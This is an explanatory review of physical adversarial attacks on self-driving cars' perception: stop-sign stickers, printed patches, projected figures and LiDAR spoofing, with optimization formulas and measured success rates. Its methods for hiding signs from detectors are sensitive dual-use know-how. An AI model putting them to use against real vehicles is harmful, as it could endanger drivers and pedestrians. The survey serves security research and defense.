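# Physical adversarial attacks on autonomous vehicles: the first report in 2017, the attack vectors found since, and the risk they pose

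## How a self-driving car perceives the road, and what a physical adversarial attack is

A physical adversarial attack on an autonomous vehicle is a deliberate change to the road scene, or a signal sent at one of the car's sensors, that causes a machine-learning system in the car to make a mistake. The attacker needs no access to the car's computers. Such an attack can use a sticker on a stop sign, a human figure projected onto the road, or a laser pulse aimed at a distance sensor. In the University of California report *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty and Chen (2024) date the first reported case to 2017 and count 56 research papers on the subject up to 2023.

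Most of this research concerns perception, the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a list of objects, signs and lanes. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a structured survey by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), found that more than 86% of the work it collected on attacks and defenses dealt with perception.

### From the sensor to the brakes

Self-driving systems usually divide the work among modules. Localization follows perception and finds the car's own position, often on a detailed map. Prediction estimates where nearby cars and people will move next. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns that plan into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out in *SoK*, a newer survey of 48 papers, that each module treats the output of the one before it as correct, so an error in perception can affect the car's steering, throttle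 and brakes. In an end-to-end design, one neural network instead maps sensor data directly to driving commands. In 2022, Shen and colleagues still saw such designs only in demonstrations.

For their own tests, the researchers built a modular system that stops at stop signs. Under its published settings, a model searches the camera image for a stop sign 20 times a second. The tracking software opens a record of the sign, called a track, only after the model has detected the sign in 4 frames (0.2 seconds' worth). It deletes the track only after 40 consecutive frames (two seconds) without a detection.

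The system also needs the distance to the sign. One version gets the distance to the next intersection from a map, using the car's GPS position. Another calculates it from the size of the sign in the image. A sign of real height $H$ that fills $h$ pixels, through a lens with a focal length of $f$ pixels, is about $fH/h$ away. The planner compares this distance with the braking distance $v^2/2a$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $a$ is a safe deceleration of 3.4 m/s². At 50 km/h, the braking distance is about 28 meters. Once the tracked sign is that close, the planner starts to slow the car, and the control module adjusts the throttle and brakes 100 times a second.

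With these settings, an attack must suppress every detection for two seconds to erase a sign that the system is already tracking. A car at a steady 50 km/h covers about 28 meters in that time. If the attack succeeds while the car is slowing down, the planner speeds the car up again. Fooling the model in only some frames is a much weaker result and may not change how the car drives.

### What the sensors measure

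A camera records a flat image of color and brightness. It is cheap, and it is the sensor that can read a sign or tell a red light from a green one, but it performs poorly in the dark and does not measure distance directly.

LiDAR sends out infrared laser pulses and times their reflections. A pulse that returns after time $t$ has hit something at distance $ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light, so an echo after 200 billionths of a second means an object is 30 meters away. Many such measurements make up a cloud of 3D points. Radar also measures distance, using radio waves, and it measures how fast an object is approaching or receding from the shift in the echo's frequency. It works in fog and rain, but its picture is much coarser than a camera's or LiDAR's.

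Many cars combine data from these sensors, a technique called sensor fusion. Early fusion merges the raw or lightly processed data before any object detection. In late fusion, each sensor's software produces its own list of objects, and the system then matches the lists, for instance by treating a camera detection and a LiDAR detection as one object if their outlines overlap enough.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

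The phrase "autonomous vehicle" covers both cars that need a human's constant attention and cars with no human at the wheel. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind the usual terms, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 feature handles both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when prompted. Level 4 needs no driver within set limits, such as a particular city, and Level 5 has no such limits. The level applies to the feature in use rather than the car, so it can change during a trip. Automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance fall outside the levels because they intervene only briefly.

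The important distinction for security is between Levels 2 and 3. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, collects crash data under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which treats Level 2 as driver assistance that requires a fully engaged driver at all times, and Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems. Millions of vehicles have Level 2 features. Driverless vehicles are fewer but no longer experimental. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Its service had reached 14 cities by September, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026).

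Researchers have tested many attacks only on driver assistance, and it is hard to say in general whether the results overstate or understate the risk to self-driving cars. If a false obstacle makes a Level 2 car brake, an attentive driver can override it, whereas a robotaxi has nobody to do so. But Level 4 cars commonly combine data from several sensors, so a picture that causes a camera error may not stop the car from perceiving the road correctly.

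### Adversarial examples

Consider a trained model $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its internal parameters. It receives an input $x$, such as an image, whose correct label is $y$. A loss function $L$ measures how far the model's output is from the correct one. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the loss small. An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and looks for a small change $\delta$ to the input that makes the loss large:

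$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the change and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on it. For an image, the limit might be that no pixel shifts by more than a few levels of brightness, so that a person wouldn't notice the change. If $x+\delta$ causes the model to make a mistake, it is an adversarial example. The usual way to find one is to compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest, then take a short step in that direction and repeat. To get a particular wrong answer $y'$, an attacker instead minimizes $L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y')$.

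This formula describes a digital attack, in which the attacker edits the pixels directly. On a road, the attacker controls only an object or a signal, and the scene, the lens and the camera's processing all affect the pixels that result. Even with pixel values that would fool the model, the attacker may be unable to print or build anything that produces them. A sticker can alter a sign but not the sky behind it, and no printer reproduces every color. The view also keeps changing. As a car closes from 50 meters to 5, the sign becomes ten times wider and taller in the image, and the angle and light change too. A pattern tuned to one frame is therefore unlikely to work in the next.

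Researchers deal with this by optimizing over many views at once, a technique known as expectation over transformation:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(t(x,\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

In this version, $x$ is the physical object, $\delta$ is the change to it, and $t(x,\delta)$ is the image a camera would take under viewing conditions $t$. The attacker maximizes the average loss over a range $T$ of distances, angles and lighting. The set $S$ contains the physically possible changes, such as patterns that fit on the sign. $S$ replaces the tight limit on pixel changes, since a sticker can be plainly visible as long as passers-by mistake it for graffiti or dirt.

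When Shen and colleagues rebuilt an early sticker attack on stop signs, they optimized a loss that also favored smooth patterns and penalized unprintable colors. These additions don't make an attack work equally well from every view. For a different stop-sign attack, they quote success rates of 32% to 94% of video frames at distances of 5 to 25 meters. Only 15 of the 48 papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed include real-world testing.

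### Classifiers, detectors and the attacker's goal

Some results concern classifiers and others concern detectors, and the two are not interchangeable. A classifier receives an image cropped to a single object and returns a label for it. A detector receives the whole camera image, finds the objects in it, and returns a box, a label and a confidence score for each one. The system then discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold (0.3 or 0.4 in the stop-sign tests above).

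An attacker can only change the label a classifier gives. A detector can fail in more ways, but it is harder to control because it produces many overlapping candidate boxes around a sign. To hide the sign, the attacker has to push the score of every box below the detection threshold. An attack's success against a classifier is therefore weak evidence that it would work against a detector.

A hiding attack prevents the system from detecting a real object or sign, so the car might drive through a stop sign. An appearing attack, which Chakraborty and Chen call a creation attack, makes the system detect something that is not there, and the car may brake for it or fail to move. In a misclassification attack, the system detects the object but labels it wrongly. For example, it may mistake a car for a pedestrian and brake. Misclassification attacks are targeted if the attacker wants a specific wrong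 label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Khan and colleagues add another goal, which applies to tracking. The attacker shifts the box around an object so that a car parked at the roadside seems to be in the lane, or a car ahead seems to leave it.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target system, including the model's parameters, and can compute the gradient directly. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has only part of this knowledge. Typically they lack the parameters but may still see the model's confidence scores, and can test which changes lower them. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows none of the internals. They can craft the attack on their own model and hope it transfers to the target, or use an effect that requires no knowledge of the model.

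Shen and colleagues classed 66.7% of the attacks in their survey as white-box, 24.1% as gray-box and 9.3% as black-box, though the harder gray-box and black-box settings were becoming more common by 2022. Carmakers rarely publish the models in their cars, so researchers usually test white-box attacks on public models, and separate tests are needed to show whether the attacks also work on commercial ones.

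### The eight attack vectors

An attack vector is the physical means by which an attack reaches the car. Chakraborty and Chen sorted the attacks in their 56 papers into eight vectors and ranked the vectors by how likely someone is to use them in real life. The table gives one example of each vector and the sensor it affects.

| Attack vector | Example | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 2D printed image | A poster of a person, placed in front of the car, passes for a pedestrian | Camera |
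| 2D patch | A computed pattern stuck on a stop sign makes the model read a different sign | Camera |
| Coated camouflage sticker | A pattern over a whole vehicle causes misclassification from any side | Camera |
| 3D object | An object with a deliberately deformed shape misleads the detector | Camera, LiDAR |
| Light projection | A projector casts a human shape in front of the car | Camera |
| Laser or infrared light | Laser light shifts points in the LiDAR's 3D cloud | LiDAR; in other attacks the camera |
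| Acoustic signal | Sound disturbs the camera's image stabilizer, and the detector mislabels objects | Camera |
| Electromagnetic interference | A field induces a voltage in the LiDAR's timing circuits and distorts the point cloud | LiDAR |

The first row differs from the two below it because a poster of a person requires no optimization and no knowledge of the model. The model correctly recognizes the person pictured, but software that relies on a camera alone has trouble telling a flat figure from a solid one.

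None of the eight vectors clearly covers radar spoofing, in which an attacker sends false radio echoes at a radar, even though Chakraborty and Chen include it in their scope. Shen and colleagues give radar spoofing its own category. They also list a translucent film with colored spots on the camera lens, and ordinary objects placed in chosen positions, such as a board that a drone holds in the air to hide the vehicle ahead from a LiDAR detector.

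Physical attacks don't include hacking in the usual sense. Malware that alters sensor data inside the car, or a compromised program that changes the messages between modules, requires internal access. Shen and colleagues call such methods cyber-layer vectors, and these accounted for only 6 (11.1%) of the attacks in their survey. Backdoors are harder to classify. An attacker tampers with a model's training so that it errs whenever a certain trigger appears. In one such attack, the trigger was a pattern on a roadside billboard, which looks like a physical attack. It counts as a cyber-layer attack because the billboard has no effect unless someone has first corrupted the model.

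## The first reported attack of 2017 and the rival claims

### The claim and its citation

Chakraborty and Chen date the first physical attack on an autonomous vehicle to 2017, citing *Adversarial Patch*, a short paper that Brown, Mané and three other Google researchers posted in December of that year. The paper is about image recognition in general.

Brown and colleagues wanted a printed patch that would make an image classifier output a chosen label whatever else was in the picture. Most earlier adversarial examples altered one particular image, but this patch had to work in scenes the attacker had never seen. The researchers therefore extended expectation over transformation to cover many background photographs and patch positions as well as many views. They optimized the patch to maximize the target label's average log-probability across all of these.

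The researchers tested patches on five public classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Most of the testing was digital, with each size of patch pasted at random places in 400 photographs. In a black-box version, they computed the patch on four of the classifiers and tried it on the fifth. For the physical test, they printed a patch and laid it on a table beside a banana. One classifier had classified the scene as "banana" with 97% confidence before the patch was added, and classified it as "toaster" with 99% confidence afterward. The patch also had some effect on a phone app it was not designed for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

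None of these tests involved a vehicle, a road sign or a driving model. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to label the patch as a toaster without mislabeling the rest of the image, so a patch beside a stop sign would not hide the sign. They also cite an earlier paper on altered stop signs, so theirs cannot be the first attack related to driving. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a defense against such patches, credits them as the first to introduce the adversarial patch, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes their work as an attack on ImageNet classifiers.

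The citation may be a mistake. Chakraborty and Chen seem to have swapped two reference numbers elsewhere in the report, since they credit a survey's statistic to a paper on LiDAR attacks and a laser attack to the survey. Their introduction also describes a patch that turns a stop sign into a speed limit sign. This example matches the stop-sign paper that Brown and colleagues cite, but Chakraborty and Chen's reference list includes only a 2018 follow-up to that paper.

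The 2017 date is also uncertain because Chakraborty and Chen searched leading academic venues for publications from 2017 to 2023. Their search cannot rule out earlier attacks.

Shen and colleagues also date the field's beginning to 2017 and start their search of leading venues in that year. But the earliest work they list is a different paper, from July 2017, expressing doubt that adversarial examples posed any threat to self-driving cars. Their survey leaves out general image classification, which would exclude the toaster patch.

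### The exchange of 2017

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) at the University of Illinois pointed out a weakness in earlier experiments, which had photographed each altered image once, from close by. If a pattern works only within a small range of distances, an approaching car will read the sign correctly in most frames, and a simple majority vote over recent frames would discard the errors.

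To test this, the researchers photographed stop signs from a car and used three standard methods to alter the images. They altered 100 images to fool YOLO, a fast public object detector, and 30 to fool a sign classifier they had trained. They then printed the cropped signs on office paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 meters. Because the prints were much smaller than real signs, these distances corresponded to a few meters on the road.

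At 0.5 meters, the most effective alteration cut YOLO's detection rate from 65% of the photographs to 29%. At 1.5 meters the effect nearly vanished, with YOLO detecting 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones. The comparison at 1.5 meters is weak, though, because YOLO was already missing most of the unaltered signs. In one test of the classifier, the attack worked better at the longer distance. The classifier recognized altered signs 70% as often as unaltered ones at 0.5 meters, but only 23% as often at 1.5 meters. Lu and colleagues attributed this to a coarser pattern that remained visible from farther away. The result fits their view that each pattern works best at a certain distance, but it also means that distance does not always weaken an attack.

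They then attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove toward it several times, with a camera on the windshield and YOLO running in the car. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. In one run, it labeled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in the rest. A small lab test suggested that the viewing angle also matters. With the camera about 20 centimeters away, YOLO mistook an altered sign for a toilet from only one angle.

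The paper's title claims more than these tests can support. The researchers had computed their patterns without optimizing for a range of views, so the patterns' failure when the view changed is unsurprising. They also acknowledged that their attack on YOLO was inefficient because it also changed outputs unrelated to the stop sign. In their more careful conclusion, they asked whether anyone could build an example that worked under many or most viewing conditions, and said that if not, adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity.

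OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), a blog post of July 17, was a response to "a claim from last week" about self-driving cars. OpenAI agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. In its example, a classifier took an adversarial picture of a cat for a desktop computer, but magnifying the picture by 0.2% undid the effect. The researchers then optimized the picture over many random changes of scale, and in a further version also over rotations, shifts and noise. The resulting images fooled the classifier across the whole range of changes. Athalye and Sutskever's *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), a paper from the same month, presented the method, which is an early form of expectation over transformation.

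This refuted the general argument that changing views must defeat an attack. It did not show that anyone could attack a car, because the target was a general image classifier and the object was a picture of a cat. Lu and colleagues later said that the version robust to both scale and rotation had obvious flaws, so few people would take it for an untouched photograph.

### The stop-sign experiment

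Later in July, a team from several American universities posted the experiment most people now associate with the subject. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) altered road signs so that a classifier would label them as different signs. They either covered the whole sign with a poster that looked like a faded version of it or added black and white stickers meant to pass for graffiti or street art. They optimized the stickers' pattern over photographs taken from many distances and angles.

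The researchers used a white-box attack against two classifiers they had built. One recognized 17 common American signs and was right on 91% of its test images. The other used German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, and was right on 95.7%.

In the lab test, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions, at distances of 1.5 to 12 meters and angles of up to 60 degrees. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier read the unaltered sign correctly and gave the altered sign the chosen wrong label from the same position. In the field test, they mounted a phone on a car and filmed the sign while driving toward it along a straight road, starting about 76 meters away and going no faster than 32 km/h. They ran the classifier on every tenth frame of the video.

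| Change to the sign | Classifier | Chosen wrong label | Success in lab images | Success in sampled video frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over a stop sign | American signs | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign | American signs | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | American signs | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | German signs | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
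| Poster with an altered arrow on a right-turn sign | American signs | Stop | 73.3% | Not reported |

The video results bear on the majority-vote argument, because a car that used one of these classifiers and voted over the sampled frames would have chosen the wrong label. Some individual readings were close, however. In one lab image of the abstract stickers, the classifier gave "speed limit 45" 37% confidence and "stop" 31%.

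The main limitation of these tests is that the researchers cropped every image to the sign by hand, while a car would have to find the sign itself and would crop it less exactly. When the team later used partly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. They produced any wrong label, including the chosen one, 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. The stickers therefore did not depend entirely on perfect crops, but the researchers still had not tested whether a system could find the sign.

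An early public account overstated the result. Schneier on Security's August 11 blog post, *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017), described it as an attack on the sign detection algorithms of self-driving cars. A commenter suggested a more accurate headline, "Researchers find a way to fool a classifier that they themselves built". The paper's abstract at the time claimed success in 100% of the testing conditions for both the stop sign and the right-turn sign. The final version's abstract gives separate lab and drive-by figures for the stickers, and the right-turn result is the 73.3% in the table.

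### Classifier against detector

In October, Lu and colleagues responded with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), for which they ran the sticker team's pictures and videos through YOLO and a second public detector, Faster R-CNN. Both detectors found every altered sign in the still images. In the videos, both detected the posters and the stickers about as well as real signs. They did even better on full-resolution videos that the sticker team supplied. Lu and colleagues published no frame counts because they considered the effect too obvious to need statistics. A later blog summary, Shepherd's *Three Paper Thursday*, gives the attack's success rate against the detectors as zero percent, but that number does not come from Lu and colleagues' paper.

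They gave several reasons why a detector should be harder to fool. Cropping a picture tightly around a sign and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and slant, so the stickers may not have been tested against the changes in view they seemed to withstand. A detector's boxes are also inexact, so the pattern's position within the box varies each time. The sticker team's classifiers worked on crops of only 32 by 32 pixels, whereas each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64, so an attacker has more of the sign to overcome. Finally, a detector can use the sign's surroundings, which a tight crop removes.

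Lu and colleagues also argued that an attack on a sign classifier poses no particular threat by itself, because no application needs to label signs already cropped from an image. Eykholt and colleagues replied in the final version of their paper that detectors were outside its scope.

The October test was limited because the sticker team had optimized its patterns for two particular classifiers, but Lu and colleagues tested them on detectors. The failure shows that the attack did not transfer to those detectors, but it provides little evidence about patterns designed for a detector. Lu and colleagues explicitly did not claim that detectors were immune, only that nobody had yet fooled one with a physical object.

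By the autumn of 2017, physical changes to road signs had fooled classifiers in a research setting. Nobody in the exchange had fooled a detector with a physical sign or tested the software of a self-driving car.

The evidence on detectors changed within about two months, partly through the skeptics' own work. In December, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported patterns that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including on physical objects, though the changes had to be large. On December 31, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) described new stickers that made YOLO miss a real stop sign in almost all frames of a video. YOLO found the sign only when the camera was about a meter away, too late for a car to react. The same stickers worked less well on Faster R-CNN. The team published the full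 attack the next year as *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018).

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objected that an attacker could more easily put a bag over a stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a self-driving car must be able to cope with a missing one anyway. This casts doubt on whether a real attacker would use stickers, though it doesn't make the sticker result wrong.

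### Earlier attacks on printed images and sensors

The participants in this exchange knew that they were not the first to test adversarial examples in the physical world. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had done so in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They altered images from ImageNet, printed them next to the originals, photographed the sheets with a phone and fed the cropped photographs to a classifier. It still misclassified a significant fraction of the altered images, although printing and photographing had changed every pixel. The researchers expected attacks with other kinds of physical objects to follow. Also in 2016, Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition systems with patterns printed on eyeglass frames.

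The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), a paper on patterns stuck to the camera itself, both credit Kurakin and colleagues with the first physical attack. Neither is referring to an attack on a car, as the 2016 experiment had no road scene or driving task.

Security researchers had meanwhile been attacking the sensors themselves, without adversarial examples. In *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, presented at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2015, Petit and colleagues blinded a driver-assistance camera with light and sent false signals to an automotive LiDAR, which registered echoes from objects that were not there. At the DEF CON hacker convention in 2016, Yan, Xu and Liu showed that they could jam and spoof the ultrasonic sensors and radar of a Tesla Model S and blind its camera.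 In *Illusion and Dazzle* (2017), Shin and colleagues overwhelmed a LiDAR with light and also made it report false points, some of them closer to the LiDAR than the attacker's own equipment was.

These experiments were closer to attacks on a real car than those with the cat, the banana or the cropped stop sign. In the 2017 sign attacks, the camera records the sticker accurately and the model misreads the image. Blinding a camera with light instead makes its image useless to any software, whether or not it uses machine learning. False LiDAR points are an intermediate case because they could lead a model to report an obstacle, but Shin and colleagues demonstrated only the false points, not the model's error. Later work on LiDAR spoofing investigated that error.

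Petit and Yan presented their work at conferences for security practitioners. Chakraborty and Chen searched academic venues from 2017 onward, so they would have missed both.

### Which attack came first

Which report came first depends on what counts as an "attack on an autonomous vehicle." The table shows whether each candidate meets four criteria: the attacker used physical means, the target was a machine-learning model, the system under attack had a driving task, and the experiment used a real vehicle or a sensor made for one. A camera that researchers mounted on a car themselves does not meet the last criterion.

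| Candidate | Physical means | Machine-learning target | Driving task | Real vehicle or its sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petit and colleagues, 2015 | Yes | No | Yes, sensing the road | Yes, separate sensors |
| *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, July 2016 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yan and colleagues, August 2016 | Yes | No, the sensors | Yes, sensing obstacles | Yes, a Tesla |
| Shin and colleagues, 2017 | Yes | No | Yes, measuring distance | Yes, a separate LiDAR |
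| Lu and colleagues, July 2017 | Yes, but the attack mostly failed | Yes, a detector and a classifier | Yes, finding stop signs | No, an added camera |
| OpenAI, July 2017 | Yes, in the form of a printable image | Yes | No | No |
| Eykholt and colleagues, July 2017 | Yes | Yes, classifiers | Yes, reading signs | No, an added phone |
| Brown and colleagues, December 2017 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Evtimov and colleagues, December 2017 | Yes | Yes, detectors | Yes, finding stop signs | No |

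The work of Petit and colleagues in 2015 is the earliest candidate if any deliberate interference with a car's sensors counts. The Tesla demonstration of 2016 is the earliest candidate if the target must be a complete car, though the car was not driverless because Tesla's Autopilot was a driver-assistance system. The printed images of 2016 are the best candidate for the first physical attack on a machine-learning model of any kind.

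Chakraborty and Chen's scope is narrower, since they count only physical attacks on the AI components a vehicle uses for perception. By that standard, 2017 is defensible, but the credit belongs to Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign experiment. Lu and colleagues had combined the same elements slightly earlier in July, which is why Shen and colleagues can list their paper as the field's first, but Lu and colleagues reported that the attack did not work.

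Even the stop-sign experiment fits the definition only loosely, because its classifiers had never been part of a vehicle. None of the candidates passes all four tests. The phrase "first physical attack on an autonomous vehicle" therefore overstates what happened in 2017. A person drove the car while a phone filmed the sign, and the researchers ran the cropped frames through a classifier, which misclassified them.

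## Printed and painted patterns on signs, objects and vehicles

In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues made stickers that fooled a sign classifier in video from a moving car. The stickers worked because the researchers had optimized them for many views at once. Later researchers adapted this approach to detectors, whole vehicles and pictures that don't start out as traffic signs.

### Optimizing over many views

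The 2018 version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, states expectation over transformation as follows, for an attacker who wants the model to output a chosen label $y'$:

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y'\mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the object's original surface and $x'$ the altered one. As before, $t$ is a set of viewing conditions drawn from a range $T$. The first term rewards a high probability for the chosen label. The second penalizes visible change by comparing the two surfaces in LAB, a color space in which pairs of colors the same distance apart look about equally different to people. The weight of this penalty is $\lambda$.

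Because no computer can average over every possible view, the program draws a small random batch of views at each step, simulates the image a camera would record in each, and computes the gradient of the average with respect to the surface colors. It then adjusts the colors slightly and repeats with a new batch. The program can compute the gradient through the simulated camera because each pixel in a simple rendering is a weighted sum of surface colors plus a background, $t(x)=Mx+b$, where the weights $M$ change with the view.

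To illustrate the averaging, suppose there are only two views of a stop sign, and the attacker compares two patterns by the probability the model gives to the wrong label.

| Pattern | Near view | Far view | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, optimized for the near view only | 0.98 | 0.04 | −1.62 |
| B, optimized for both views | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.51 |

Pattern A is far better up close, but B has the higher average and fools the model in both views. The logarithm heavily penalizes a near-total failure in one view, so A scores no better than a pattern that reaches only 0.20 in each. A better average doesn't guarantee success, however. A pattern with 0.25 in both views would beat A with a score of −1.39, but the model would probably still read the sign correctly both times. Researchers therefore have to measure the success rate from photographs or video of the printed pattern.

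Making an attack work from more viewpoints generally requires a larger change to the object. Athalye and his co-authors made a 3D-printed turtle that a general image classifier labeled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints and "turtle" in 2. The classifier gave their baseball the intended label, "espresso", in only 59 of 100 photographs.

### The stop-sign objective

Eykholt and colleagues called their method Robust Physical Perturbations. Its objective adds terms for the limits of a real sign and a real printer:

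$$\min_{\delta}\;\lambda\|M_x\cdot\delta\|_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

The change in color is $\delta$. The mask $M_x$ is a grid of ones and zeros that confines the change to certain parts of the sign, such as areas shaped like graffiti. The first term penalizes the size of the change inside the mask.

NPS, the non-printability score, penalizes colors that a printer cannot reproduce:

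$$\mathrm{NPS}=\sum_{\hat p\in R(\delta)}\;\prod_{p'\in P}|\hat p-p'|$$

For each color $\hat p$ in the pattern, the formula multiplies the distances between $\hat p$ and each of the printable colors $P$. If $\hat p$ exactly matches a printable color, that distance is zero, so the product is zero.

The last term measures how far the model's output is from the attacker's chosen label $y^*$, averaged over sampled images $x_i$ of the sign. The function $T_i$ rotates and scales the sticker to match the sign in each image. Eykholt and colleagues used both computer-altered images and photographs of real signs, because simulated changes alone can miss physical effects.

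The researchers also found that the position of the stickers mattered. They first optimized over the whole sign with a penalty that favors changing few pixels, which showed where the classifier was most sensitive, and then placed the stickers there. The method also works on other objects. A general image classifier identified a microwave oven with one sticker on it as a phone in 9 of 10 photographs.

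### Detectors

An attacker who wants to hide a sign from a detector has many candidate boxes to suppress. YOLO v2, the version that the same team attacked in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, divides an image into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. The team replaced the classifier's loss with the highest stop-sign probability in any box:

$$J_d(x,y)=\max_{s\in S^2,\,b\in B}P\big(s,b,y,f_\theta(x)\big)$$

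where $s$ is a cell, $b$ is a box and $y$ is the stop-sign label. Once this maximum is below the detection threshold, no stop sign remains in the output.

The first patterns failed whenever the sign moved to another part of the image, so the researchers added random positions and rotations to the optimization. They also replaced the size penalty with a penalty on differences between neighboring pixels, because smoother patterns worked from farther away.

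The researchers tested two versions of the attack, a poster that covered the sign and a pair of rectangular stickers placed on it. The table shows the share of video frames in which each detector missed the sign. The attack was white-box for YOLO v2 and black-box for Faster R-CNN.

| Pattern | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
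| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The videos began only 9 meters from the sign, but a car at 50 km/h has to start braking about 28 meters away. The team also tried an appearing attack, in which stickers on an office wall and a cupboard made YOLO v2 detect nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) directly attacked Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector that first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each one. Several regions usually cover the same sign, so the researchers minimized the average loss over all of them. The detector discards surplus regions in a step that has no usable gradient, so they ran the first stage, treated the surviving regions as fixed, optimized against the second stage, and repeated the process.

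The researchers changed only the red part of the sign and left the white lettering alone so that people could still read it. For the road test, they put each printed sign beside a real one in a parking lot and drove toward the pair from about 60 meters away at 8 to 24 km/h. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame.

| Attacker's goal | Frames | Read as the chosen object | Read as a stop sign | Nothing detected |
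|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 405 | 190 | 1 | 214 |
| "Sports ball" | 445 | 160 | 0 | 284 |
| Any error | 367 | Not applicable | 0 | 361 |

In the remaining frames, the detector gave other labels, such as "bird". The attack was much more reliable at hiding the sign than at producing a particular wrong label. It also depended heavily on knowing the model. When Chen and colleagues tried their indoor photographs of the "any error" sign on seven other detectors, six found a stop sign in all 15. The patterns that worked were also conspicuous. Fainter versions meant to make the detector see a "person" succeeded in only 13% of the indoor photographs, against 87% for the strong version.

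*Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) extended hiding attacks to cars, and appearing attacks to people and traffic lights, on Faster R-CNN and the newer YOLO v3.

### Logos and blank signs

Most of the sign attacks above start from a traffic sign, but a classifier assigns a label to any image it receives. *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) started instead from logos and blank colored disks, which were unlike anything in the classifier's training set. An unaltered logo is usually harmless because its label changes from frame to frame and has low confidence, which lets a system discard it. The attack optimizes the logo until the classifier consistently gives it one traffic-sign label with high confidence.

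The researchers' test system found circular signs automatically, whereas the 2017 classifier tests had relied on hand-cropped images. They mounted 76-centimeter prints on a pole and drove toward them from about 25 meters at 16 km/h. In frames where the system detected a sign, the classifier gave the chosen label 96.5% of the time for altered blank signs, 92.8% for altered traffic signs and 52.5% for logos. Each figure is an average over two signs that had already done well in simulation.

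That selection matters even more for the black-box results. When the researchers ran the same videos through a second classifier, it gave their best blank sign the chosen label in 97.7% of frames with a detection. But only 3.3% of the blank signs and 14.3% of the logos in the full digital set fooled the second classifier, even though it was trained on the same data as the first. An attacker who could not test patterns beforehand should expect results closer to the lower figures.

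*DARTS* also describes signs with a ridged plastic lens over two interleaved pictures, so that the driver sees one sign and the camera another. The classifier correctly identifies the sign in the camera's picture. Sitawarin and colleagues photographed such signs indoors from 1.9 meters away, and their system read a different sign when the camera was lower. Their lens requires the driver's and camera's lines of sight to differ by at least 12.5 degrees. At 10 meters, the driver's eyes and the camera would have to be about 2.2 meters apart, which is not the case in an ordinary car, so the trick is unlikely to work until the car is very close.

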